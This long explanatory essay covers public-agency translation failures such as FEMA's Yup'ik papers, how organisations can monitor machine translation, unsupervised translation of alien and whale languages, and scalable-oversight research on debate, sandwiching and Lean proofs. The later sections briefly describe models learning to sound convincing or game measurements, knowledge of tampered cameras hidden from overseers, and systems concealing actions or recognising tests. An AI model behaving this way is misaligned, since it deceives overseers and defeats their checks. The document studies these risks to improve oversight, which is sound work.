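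People disagree about how much harm the papers did. FEMA told Thiessen that nobody was denied aid because of the errors. A state official said they caused no delays, since residents could also register in person, online or by phone. Holton pointed out that many residents can read the English with difficulty. But anyone who gave up on the unintelligible papers and never applied would not appear in an agency's application figures. Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former assistant secretary of Indian affairs, called the papers an insult to people whose schools had once beaten them for speaking these languages.

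### What changed at FEMA

In KYUK's *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translations* (2023), FEMA's tribal affairs advocate said that the case was "not a systemic issue". Eight months later, the civil rights office of FEMA's parent department was investigating whether the problem was systemic and whether FEMA had broken any laws or its own policies, according to Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information was sent to Alaska* (2023). The office cited KYUK's reporting. KYUK and High Country News both covered the case again in 2025, but neither reported what the investigation found.

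FEMA told High Country News that it now uses only Alaska-based vendors for Alaska Native languages and requires a second quality review of every translation. The second review matters more, because nobody who could read the languages had checked the papers before FEMA released them. An Alaska-based vendor may still use a translator who works in the wrong variety of a language. FEMA's slides on the storm distinguish two kinds of Yup'ik and two of Iñupiaq. The federal Election Assistance Commission confused two such varieties, according to High Country News, when it published a voter registration form in Siberian Yupik instead of Yugtun, which has about ten times as many speakers.

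Nobody has shown that AI produced the Merbok papers. Accent on Languages never explained publicly what happened, and the passages copied from an old book look more like the work of a dishonest or desperate person than of a translation program. But FEMA, like an office that publishes unchecked machine output, had text it could not read and no independent reader to check it. A modern translation system might have made the error harder to find. Yugtun speakers could see at once that the papers were nonsense, but a fluent notice with the wrong deadline might have stayed up for months.

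### The dispute after Typhoon Halong

In October 2025 the remnants of Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region. Prisma International of Minneapolis was the company, mentioned earlier, whose search for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers worried local translators. It posted its advertisement the day before the government declared a disaster. Prisma had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times, and its representative told Yup'ik speakers that it was a FEMA contractor. FEMA would not confirm whether it planned to use Prisma in Alaska. Such a plan would be hard to reconcile with FEMA's rule on Alaska-based vendors.

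The advertisement asked translators to use a computer-assisted translation tool. Such tools often just store glossaries and earlier translations, so this alone doesn't show that AI would write the drafts. But Prisma says on its website that it combines AI with human expertise. According to High Country News, clients can ask for human translators only, so FEMA could have ended much of the dispute by saying whether it would do so. In its reply, FEMA did not directly address whether it had any policy on AI.

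Prisma contacted Jimmie, who doubted that AI could build Yup'ik words correctly. No faulty Halong translation is known, so the case isn't evidence that AI failed. But it does show a gap in FEMA's second review, at least as the agency described it. Nobody is required to tell the reviewer that a machine wrote the draft, and a reviewer who knew would have more reason to look for invented words.

FEMA may have less freedom than other agencies to stop translating. In an October 2026 memo, the Attorney General told agencies to end multilingual assistance unless the law requires it, and FEMA's slides cite a disaster-relief law that bans discrimination based on English proficiency.

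### Other public failures

In early 2021 the Virginia Department of Health wrote on its website that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required". Google translated this into Spanish as "la vacuna no es necesaria", which can mean that the vaccine isn't needed. The error stayed up for nearly a month, according to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*. Students at George Mason University noticed it and their teacher raised it in a state advisory group, according to an account published by the American Translators Association.

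In WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website*, the department's spokesperson defends the wording, arguing that many Spanish speakers read the phrase as intended. That may be true, but "obligatoria" (mandatory) would have avoided the second meaning. The department later changed the sentence but not the process behind it. The next month, Graham reports in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*, the department's new vaccine registration site also used Google Translate.

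Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, reacted much faster and more drastically. In February 2025 its automatic Chinese subtitles used the Chinese name, Diaoyu, for islands that Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. The system turned the English broadcast into English subtitles and then machine-translated those, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). A fixed glossary might have handled the name, but NHK shut down the subtitles in all nine languages that day, so viewers who relied on the other eight lost theirs too.

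In August 2026 South Korea's defence ministry published a glossary with obvious errors, even though people had checked it. The glossary covered 562 military terms in five languages, for soldiers unfamiliar with Korean. Park (2026), in *'Pretty officer'?*, found that the English version turned "petty officer" into "pretty officer", defined a check for rounds left in a gun as bad weather, and defined a cold-weather jacket as a watch that plays music. Definitions seem to have been matched with the wrong terms, which could happen with or without AI, and Park doesn't say whether the ministry used any. Ten soldiers who had lived abroad had helped to choose the terms and verify the translations. Their experience abroad was no substitute for tested competence, and anyone who read the finished English pages could have spotted errors like the jacket definition.

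Courts have uncovered translation errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a post on an interpreter's blog (rpstranslations, 2026), describes a Kansas trooper who used Google Translate in 2017 to ask a driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish was closer to "Can I find the car?", as Google's own back-translation showed. A federal court excluded the drugs the trooper found because it was not satisfied that the driver had clearly consented. In a similar Pennsylvania case, the trooper used his phone even though he had consent forms translated by professionals in his vehicle. Both defendants had lawyers with a strong reason to examine the exact words, but few readers of a hospital leaflet have such help.

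| Case | Missing check | Who noticed | Time until correction | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska, 2022 | a speaker reading the papers before release | speakers and congressional staff | about a month | papers removed, new vendor, later a second review |
| Virginia, 2021 | review by a qualified translator | students | nearly a month | one sentence |
| NHK, 2025 | control of sensitive names | an employee | same day | service ended |
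| South Korea, 2026 | a careful reading of the finished pages | not reported | at least three weeks | apology and a promised review |
| Kansas, 2017 | an interpreter | interpreters in the court case | over eight months | evidence excluded |

MacroBusiness' *Ethical considerations in machine translation usage in government settings* says that New York's emergency drones broadcast Spanish flood warnings in 2024 that native speakers could not understand. The column blames machine translation but doesn't say what the wording was, who complained or what the city corrected, so it supports little beyond the claim itself. Spoken warnings are also hard to report, because a resident who hears a few garbled seconds from a passing drone has no text to show a neighbour.

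### Why a list of failures gives no error rate

Readers have to find an error before a journalist can write about it. Suppose one in 200 people who read a serious error both notices it and tells the publisher. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of n readers reports it is:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/200)^n

Suppose each reader has a one-in-200 chance of exposing a translation error. The chance that at least one reader exposes it is over 99% with 1,000 readers, but about 18% with 40, perhaps everyone who received a clinic's Dinka leaflet. The one-in-200 figure is invented, and the real one would be far lower for a wrong dose in a fluent sentence than for an absurd mistake, such as a polar bear in an aid application. Published cases therefore overrepresent widely read languages and absurd mistakes. They also can't show whether machines do worse than people, because nobody has counted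 the unchecked translations produced by either.

A good system can also produce a long list of errors. Canada's federal government began introducing its own translation tool, GCtranslate, across departments in April 2026. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that the tool made many errors in its first six months. But according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), it had translated over 300 million words by June. That is about 15 million sentences of 20 words, so even one serious error in every 10,000 sentences would mean 1,500 serious errors. Canada also has millions of people who can read both English and French, so the tool's errors are unusually likely to be noticed.

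### Monitoring published output

A deployer needs a way for readers to complain in their own language. A voicemail number or a messaging account that accepts recordings works for people who speak the language but don't write it. Someone qualified should translate the invitation to complain, because a machine that mistranslates the leaflet may mistranslate the invitation too. The number should appear in large digits beside a picture of a phone. Holton thought a website reference might be the only useful information left in the Merbok papers, and a phone number would also remain usable in a bad translation. The deployer also needs to arrange in advance for someone to interpret the messages, and that person should be able to get a dangerous text taken down the same day.

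The source text should appear beside the translation, or at least one tap away, with a date and version number on both. A reader who knows no English gains little from this directly, but a daughter, neighbour or caseworker who reads both languages can compare the two. Someone who calls to report an error can also say which sentence is wrong. For warnings delivered by phone or drone, the office can publish the script online.

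Complaints will miss errors that readers can't see, so the deployer should keep having reviewers compare random samples with the source. If 2% of sentences contain a serious error, a reviewer must read about 150 to be fairly sure of finding one, which takes three months at 50 sentences a month. A hospital that sends out instructions every day may need a larger monthly sample to find errors sooner. The deployer should sample widely read pages more heavily, since an error there reaches more people.

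Staff can do some of this checking themselves. Public Health Post's *Vaccinations Lost in Translation* describes a Massachusetts COVID-19 website that sent people who chose Spanish to an English appointment page. High Country News found many dead links to health announcements in Indigenous languages on a federal website. Anyone who clicked on the links once a month would have found both faults. Staff should also check that every translation includes any updates to the English.

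**The deployer should test again whenever the vendor changes the model.** The Government of Canada plans to retrain GCtranslate periodically and has translators assess the quality of its results. Vendors may not announce a change, but a deployer can look for one without reading the target language. It can run the same 100 private sentences through the system every week and use a simple program to compare the new translations with the old. Some systems vary their wording between runs, so staff should first measure how much variation is normal. A sudden jump in variation suggests the vendor has changed something.

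The reviewer then needs to read only the translations that changed. The reviewer should list each new serious error separately, because an average score can hide one. Each error that a reader reports should be added to the test set, because a later version may bring it back. If a website retranslates a page each time someone opens it, a model change can also alter text that a reviewer has approved. The deployer should publish a stored copy of the approved text instead.

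### Reaching people who read the wrong version

Correcting a web page doesn't reach people who have already read it. When the deployer releases a text, it should record where every copy goes, so it can send corrections to the same radio stations, clinics and mailing lists. FEMA knew of two radio stations and two newspapers that had received copies, but handouts at a large gathering are much harder to trace. South Korea's ministry had already distributed 3,000 printed glossaries.

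How much a deployer does to correct an error should depend on what readers may have done because of it. If a translation gave the wrong dose, the hospital should telephone each patient who received it, with a qualified interpreter on the call. If a notice gave the wrong deadline, the agency should extend the deadline for everyone who might have relied on the notice, without making them prove that they read the faulty version. If a library's sign gave the wrong holiday hours, replacing the sign is enough.

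A correction needs to state what was wrong. For example, "An earlier version suggested that you do not need the vaccine. We recommend it, but it is your choice" would help a Spanish reader who had decided against vaccination, whereas "We have updated our vaccine information" would not. A qualified person should write the correction in the target language, since a second mistranslation would be hard to explain. The deployer should keep a copy of the faulty version to answer callers who ask what they read, but take it off the web so that crawlers don't collect it.

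### Who answers for the error

The deployer should answer to the readers, because it chose the system or contractor and decided to publish. A resident of western Alaska had no contract with Accent on Languages and no way to inspect its work, so the civil rights office investigated FEMA. The US health rule also puts the duty on the hospital or insurer, even when a vendor supplies the software.

FEMA's contractor, Accent on Languages, refunded the agency $3,385.13, the price of the Yup'ik and Iñupiaq work, according to High Country News. The refund went to FEMA rather than to residents, and it was less than half the average payment to a successful aid applicant, which KYUK put at roughly $7,600. Losing the contract may not have cost the company much either. FEMA said in January 2023 that it no longer worked with Accent on Languages, but Alaska Public Media later found nearly $480,000 in other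 FEMA contracts with the company in a federal database. It was unclear how much of that FEMA had paid.

Software vendors are usually less at fault when a customer ignores their warnings. MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* reports that Google cautions medical providers against using its free tool for medical translation. Virginia used the tool, and its other main sources of translations were three marketing agencies that didn't list translation among their services. A vendor is more clearly at fault if it hides a known weakness or changes the model without giving the notice it promised.

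Organisations can also shift responsibility to their staff. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) tells employees that they remain responsible for complying with the language law. It strongly recommends consulting the government's translators when errors could affect safety or public services, and revision typically takes one business day. This arrangement is fair if employees have time to wait, but an English-speaking ranger must decide whether to consult a translator based only on the English text and its purpose.

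Sometimes the platform, rather than the author, deploys the translation. In *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique* (2026), a minister blames X's software for naming the wrong Bangladeshi politician. If a platform translates a post automatically, the author may never see the translation, and the platform should be responsible for it.

When a vendor, a contractor and an agency each assume that another has checked the text, all three can sign off on a translation that nobody has checked. The contract should name the person who will compare the translation with the source, require the contractor to disclose any machine drafting or subcontracting, and specify who pays for corrections and for getting them to readers. At the agency, one official should approve each release after seeing the reviewer's record. Any employee should be able to hold a document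 until a speaker of the language has read it, including someone like Kempton who can see only that the alphabet looks wrong.

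## Languages that no one can translate

If somebody knows both languages, an agency can hold a notice until that person has checked it. Most of the automatic checks described earlier also depend on bilinguals, who wrote the reference translations and rated the examples that scoring programs learned from. Researchers who hope to translate sperm whale calls have no bilinguals to ask. AI researchers have also used an imaginary case like this to think about how people could supervise a system that knows things they don't.

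### A fluent model and no bilingual judge

In *"Unsupervised" translation as a safety problem* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that people have plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but no translations between the two and no bilingual speakers. A language model trained on both becomes fluent in each. In some sense the model must have learned a lot about what Klingon words mean, but people still need a way to train it to explain those meanings to them.

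Christiano didn't expect every phrase to have an English equivalent. A good answer might be that a word names a small animal familiar to most Klingon speakers, probably something like a frog. He wanted a way to reward the model for giving the best answer it could, including stating any uncertainty. Methods for translating without matched texts already existed, but he saw no reason to think they drew out everything a model had learned.

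Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers is better. That fails here because a judge who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two explanations of a Klingon sentence is right. The judge would probably choose the one that sounded better, so the model would learn to sound convincing.

Another proposal for supervising AI is debate, in which two models defend different answers and a person judges which has the better case. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They could cite passages that contain the word, but each would be weak evidence, and the judge would have to weigh many of them. To interpret a single passage, the models would have to agree on its other words, which might be no easier than agreeing on "qapla". They also might not be able to cite the evidence they learned the word from, just as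 a fluent Spanish speaker can't list all the sentences that taught them a word.

Christiano argues that this will become a common problem. In 2020, most of a language model's knowledge came from people, so a developer could in principle hire somebody with that knowledge. That won't work for knowledge that a model discovers for itself. An owner who ignores a model's intuition that a business plan will make money may fall behind competitors, but one who follows it can judge the model only by measured results. The model may then learn to improve the measurements instead of the business. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a similar problem that doesn't involve a foreign language. In their example, a model that predicts what cameras will show may "know" that somebody has tampered with them, while the people watching see nothing wrong.

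Some evidence from real models suggests that they can learn to translate without being taught to. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) attributes this ability to bilingual text that happened to be in the training data. But Fu, Liu and colleagues note that the ability persists even when developers remove sentences paired with their translations. Other links between the languages may remain, such as foreign words quoted in passing, and Klingon would lack those. Researchers also needed people who already knew both languages to confirm that these models translated well.

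### A helper that explains Klingon

Christiano's tentative solution uses a second model, the helper, whose job is to explain Klingon to people:

1. Developers train the helper alongside the main language model.
2. They show a person part of a Klingon text and ask which word comes next. The person relies on the helper's explanations.
3. They adjust the helper so that the person's predictions improve.
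4. A person then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and these judgements train a translator.

Predicting the next word is attractive because even people who don't know Klingon can check each guess against the actual next word in the text.

But a bad explanation can still lead to the right guess. One reader of the post imagined a Klingon list of fruit in which the next word means "pineapple". The helper could tell the person which word to write, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Another reader thought that wrong meanings would usually lead to wrong predictions, but wasn't sure that this would correct the helper enough. Christiano himself had recognised that the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model unless developers can favour helpers that explain over helpers that just give the answer. He had no credible way to do this in general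 and described the scheme as a "vague hope".

One alternative readers suggested was to have two models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary and a judge choose the one that was more useful for understanding a random passage. This would avoid arguing about one word at a time. Christiano replied that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, and that the best test of usefulness was probably whether it helped someone predict the next word, which brought the discussion back to the helper. He conceded that he had been a little too pessimistic about translation, where a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain terms might be enough.

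Another suggestion was to have the model continue an English report in which researchers explain a Klingon phrase. At best, the model would predict what human researchers would conclude, so it would not help people go beyond those conclusions. A third reader proposed starting with a text whose first half was in Klingon, having the translator produce the second half, and rewarding it if the Klingon model assigned the result a high probability. But a translator could earn that reward by writing predictable Klingon, regardless of what the English said.

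### When the texts alone could be enough

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2023) examines when it is possible to work out the correct translation, defined as what a mermaid fluent in both English and whale would write. Where English has no words for something, she might write "(something about echolocation)".

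In their Welsh example, the pattern of who eats whom is enough to match the words to English. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Separately, four English sentences state that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English. "Eog" is the other word that appears with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog".

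The general method considers many possible translators and chooses the one whose English output is most plausible overall. A language model scores the plausibility, and its scores reflect facts about the world as well as grammar. GPT-3, for example, rated a calf nursing from its mother as more than 1,000 times likelier than a calf nursing from its father.

In the mathematical version of the Welsh example, each language describes relations between concepts. With high probability, the translator's error rate is at most a constant multiple of:

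log n / (α² × d) + (1/α) × √(r × log n / m)

Here n is the number of concepts in English, r the number in the other language, d the average number of relations per concept in English, and m the number of sentences collected. α measures how much the two languages agree on which relations hold, from just above 0 to 1. More recordings shrink the second term but not the first. The first shrinks only if the languages describe more relations or agree more often, so a rich language is easier to decipher than a simple one. If agreement halves, each concept needs four times as many relations to compensate.

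A second model assumes no grammar. It eliminates wrong translators when they produce statements that are absurd in both languages, such as one about dying three times tomorrow. Suppose there are a million wrong translators, and each has a 10% chance of producing an absurdity on each sentence. After 100 sentences, about 27 would survive (1,000,000 × 0.9^100). After 200, there would almost certainly be none. This works only if the translators must follow fairly simple, consistent rules, because a translator that could treat every sentence as a special case could turn any recording into a sensible story.

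Consistency also helps expose smaller mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a whale conversation about a reef in which a translator changes "reef" to "ocean basin". If the change appears in only one paragraph, the paragraphs contradict each other. If it appears throughout, the translation has the whales reporting many sea turtles in the deep basin, and GPT-3 assigned that version a probability about 1,000 times lower than the original.

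Some substitutions would be much harder to catch. Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues (2025), in *Alligators All Around*, found that translation systems for low-resource languages tend to confuse words of the same kind, such as "lion" with "alligator" or "orange" with "purple". Many stories about lions would be just as plausible with alligators. They reduced the problem by giving a language model a bilingual word list, but whale researchers don't have one.

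The theory also shows only that the texts could contain enough information, not that a computer could find the translation in a reasonable time. It assumes that the right translator is among the candidates and that the language model never rules out a true translation. The experiments used artificial data, with nine or ten concepts in the version about relations. They support the mathematics but don't show that whale calls are rich enough for the method to work.

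### Shuffling the translation

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, turn the idea of consistency into a practical test called ShufflEval. It needs no reference translation and nobody who knows the source language:

1. Split the source into segments, such as the turns in a conversation.
2. Translate each segment separately, without showing the translator the others.
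3. Put the translated segments in a random order.
4. Ask a judge whether the original or the shuffled order makes more sense.
5. Repeat with other random orders and count how often the original wins.

Translating the segments separately is essential, because a system given a whole article can invent a coherent one of its own. If it is given one paragraph at a time and invents each translation, nothing makes the invented paragraphs fit together.

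The team gives the example of an article in Santali, an Indian language, about a railway line in Patna. Given the whole article, GPT-3.5 produced an essay about tribal children and wild animals, and GPT-4 described a religious text. Given one paragraph at a time, GPT-3.5 moved from forest fires to a fable about a thirsty crow, and GPT-4 moved from a famine to the history of dreams. GPT-5 stayed on the topic of the railway.

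For a translation T with k segments, the loss is the share of shuffled versions that the judge prefers to the original:

loss(T) = (1 / (k! − 1)) × Σ ρ(T, T′)

The sum covers every other possible order, T′. The value of ρ is 1 if the judge finds T′ more plausible than T, and 0 otherwise. The ShufflEval score is 1 minus the loss, so a higher score is better and guessing gives about 0.5.

Suppose a translated whale conversation has three turns: "Shall we dive?", "Not yet, we only just came up" and "Then I'll wait ten breaths." There are five other orders (3! − 1). Most make little sense, but a judge might prefer the one that starts with "Not yet" and ends with "Shall we dive?" If the judge prefers the original to the other four, the loss is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. Six segments have 719 other orders, so Paradise and colleagues tried ten at random for each text. They ran each comparison twice,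 swapping which version came first, because some judges favour the first one they see.

### Testing the test

The team first checked the judge on ordinary English, using the opening paragraphs of 100 Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 identified the original order 61% of the time and GPT-5 96%, so the team chose GPT-5. A test like this would have been hard to automate a few years earlier.

Paradise and colleagues then had 15 OpenAI models translate ten Wikipedia articles from each of ten low-resource languages. The articles have English versions, so GPT-4 could also score each translation against a reference. The team repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented for imaginary aliens. The table gives the correlations between the ShufflEval scores and the reference-based scores.

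| Scores compared | Low-resource languages | Constructed languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each article and translator separately | 0.54 | not reported |
| Averages for each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averages for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Like ordinary quality scores, the test is much better at ranking translators than at judging one article. A correlation of 0.54 means ShufflEval accounts for about 29% of the variation in the reference-based scores. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the references, because Wikipedia articles in different languages are rarely exact translations of one another. The figure of 0.96 is high, but the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so it doesn't show that ShufflEval can tell two good systems apart.

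The constructed languages are less like an unknown language than they might seem, because each translator received a description of the language and its speakers that was at least 67,000 characters long, and nobody has such a description for sperm whales. The team excluded two of the 15 models because they couldn't process that much text. GPT-5 also wrote the alien texts and their English references, then judged the translations, including its own. Self-preference is less of a concern here than in ordinary quality estimation, since both versions in each comparison contain the same words.

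### What a score can certify

If a translator invents everything, its score should be close to 0.5 over many texts. A score reliably above 0.5 is evidence that something in the source affected the output. A single text isn't enough, because even if the ten comparisons were independent, a translator that invents everything would win at least eight of them about 5% of the time.

But the translator may have preserved very little of the original. If every paragraph began with a number, a system that translated only the numbers could get a perfect score. Paradise and colleagues point out that anyone reading the output would notice. The problem would be harder to notice if whales began conversations with one call and ended them with another. A system could translate these calls as "hello" and "goodbye", invent everything between them, and still score above chance.

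Errors that don't disturb the order can also pass. GPT-5's translation of the railway article has passenger trains starting in 1974, while the English version has them continuing until 1974. Both accounts are coherent. Replacing "lion" with "alligator" throughout a story, or 500 mg with 50 mg in a medical conversation, would hardly affect the score.

A low score is also ambiguous. The team imagines cows repeatedly calling "I'm here. Where are you?" A perfect translation would score about 0.5 because the calls make as much sense in any order. The same would apply to an animal with a few fixed calls that each stand for a whole message. Researchers could instead compare those calls with the animals' locations and behavior.

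The test could still be useful for human languages whose speakers are hard to reach. A clinic that receives messages in Dinka could have a system translate an exchange one message at a time, then check whether the English makes more sense in the original order than when shuffled. This might expose the wholly invented conversations that earlier systems produced from Dinka. It wouldn't help with a leaflet translated from English into Dinka unless the judge could read Dinka reliably. A good score also wouldn't make translated dosage instructions safe to follow.

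### Checking translators of animal calls

Biologists often test what a call means by playing it to animals and watching their response. Paradise and colleagues want to reduce the need for playback because it can do harm. They cite research in which male sperm whales abandoned feeding and resting dives after hearing killer whale calls, and song sparrows exposed to constant predator noise produced about 40% fewer young.

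They also calculate how much accuracy researchers might lose by listening without running experiments. If an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, listening on a quarter of the budget gives a loss within about 0.05 of the best that experiments could achieve, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds even if every experiment reveals a full bit of information about the right translator. But the result applies to whichever measure of loss the researchers choose. If they choose ShufflEval, a translator could come within 0.05 of the best score and still confuse lions with alligators. The team accepts that experiments may be particularly useful for fine distinctions and unfamiliar situations.

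The Coller Dolittle Challenge, a prize for communicating with animals, requires entries to use the animal's own signals in more than one context and show a measurable response, according to the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize for latest step forward* (2026). The grand prize requires an animal to communicate with researchers without recognising that they are human. So far the annual prize has rewarded more modest work. CFTAU's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026) reports that Julie Elie won the 2026 prize for showing that zebra finches classify their calls more by meaning than by sound. In The Brussels Times' *Animals-humans*, Professor Yovel, explaining the first award, admits that the competing projects did not really meet all the criteria and were hard to compare.

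An animal's response to a played call shows that the call matters to it, but not that the English translation is right. A whale that swims towards a loudspeaker might have heard "food here", "come here" or "who are you?" Testing the call in several contexts can rule out some of these meanings. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a long exchange might not show whether the translation is right, because two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

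*Proposal: Deciphering Electrocommunication with MARL and Unsupervised Machine Translation* argues that animals' lives are too different from ours for matching their signals directly with human language to work well. It suggests simulating animals that develop their own signals, starting with weakly electric fish, and comparing those signals with real ones. Researchers could record what each simulated fish sensed and did, and check translations against that record. They would still have to show that real fish use their signals in the same way.

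Anyone testing a whale translator should also replace its input, for example with recordings of empty ocean. If the translator produces equally sensible conversations from those recordings, it is not translating whales. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of systems that turn brain activity into language, includes shuffled signals and noise among the controls for finding out what explains a system's score.

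## What carries over to overseeing superhuman AI

A whale translator that passes every available test may still be wrong. AI safety researchers expect people to have the same difficulty checking the work of AI systems more capable than humans. Scalable oversight is their term for methods of supervising AI work that people could not judge unaided, such as a very long proof or a large computer program.

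Like the deployer, the overseer has to accept or reject work, and is responsible for the decision, without being able to see directly whether the work is good. This can happen even when the AI is no cleverer than people in general. Google Translate is better at Chinese than a physician who knows none, so the physician can't judge its translations directly.

The practical checks on translations have counterparts in scalable oversight, but some match better than others.

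| Check on a translation | Counterpart in oversight | How close is the match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality score | one model grades another's work | close, since the overseer can't check the grade either |
| Back-translation | software turns a formal statement or a model's internal activity into English | close for formal statements, looser for internal activity |
| Qualified reviewer | experts grade the overseers' decisions | close for as long as experts exist |
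| Two reviewers and an adjudicator | two models debate before a judge | loose, since the adjudicator knows the language and the judge lacks the expertise |
| Planted errors | researchers build a model with a known fault | close, unless the model recognises the test |
| Readers' complaints | investigators study incidents | loose, since a system might hide what it did |

### Sandwiching

Oversight methods are hard to test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate the tasks that need such methods. Sandwiching avoids the problem by using tasks that some people can already judge. As *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, the model's ability falls between that of laypeople and experts. The laypeople supervise the model without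 expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. Researchers then change the method and try again.

The experiment with Chinese discharge instructions was close to a sandwiching study, with physicians who knew no Chinese as the laypeople and bilingual physicians as the experts.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early sandwiching experiment on two hard question-answering tasks, one with exam questions and one with long stories that participants had little time to read. Participants could question an unreliable AI assistant in a chat window, and they did better than either the assistant alone or participants working unaided. The researchers called this a simple proof of concept. The assistant made mistakes, but nobody had trained it to mislead.

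### Debate experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Two copies of a language model had the text, and each argued for a different answer. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any arguments. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

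Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Similarly, some of the English speakers deciding whether to share Spanish health advice abandoned correct decisions because of a language model's fluent explanations.

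Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weak models and used a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat having the judge answer alone when only the debaters had the text, but that comparison gave mixed results when everyone had the same information. Debate may therefore be better at showing a judge hidden evidence than at making up for a judge's lack of skill. A person who knows no Klingon lacks the skill, so seeing the passage wouldn't help them.

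Later experiments used questions closer to real disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 from the models' arguments, without access to the scientific articles the models cited. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise, and tried to ensure that judges didn't already know the answers. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real gain that still left them wrong more than 40% of the time. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). Judges who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, so an overseer could send the less confident decisions elsewhere.

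The finding that weaker AI judges didn't improve seems to conflict with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), but the tasks differ. There, a weak judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict serves as a training reward. Judging one proposed answer with a critic's help may be easier than correcting one's own belief. The same paper summarises Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured oversight in four games. For the same skill gap between overseer and system, debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

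### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has a check that doesn't depend on persuading anyone. The proof assistant Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, barring a bug in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which is a translation problem.

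Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers a, b and c and a power n of at least 3, and a careless formal version reads:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but would never accept a proof of it, so the mistake would be discovered.

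A mistranslated theorem is more dangerous when the resulting statement is true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function f on a closed, bounded, non-empty set reaches a maximum, meaning there is one point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the translator swaps the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean will accept a proof of it, and the certificate will look the same as one for the real theorem, just as a fluent label with the wrong dose looks like a correct one.

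Sometimes the formal code does not cover a paper's main claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did so, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Still, the checking helps. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

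OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, released on 24 November 2026, shows how little a person may need to read to know what a machine-checked proof establishes. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that describes how many arithmetic operations it takes to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers. Many researchers expected it to be 2, and OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a short, readable file that defines the permitted operations, how much each one counts toward the total, and the exponent, and states the theorem. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an outside rebuild of the full 257,771-line proof. Two separate checking programs accepted it. A mathematician can find out what they accepted by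 reading the short file rather than the full proof.

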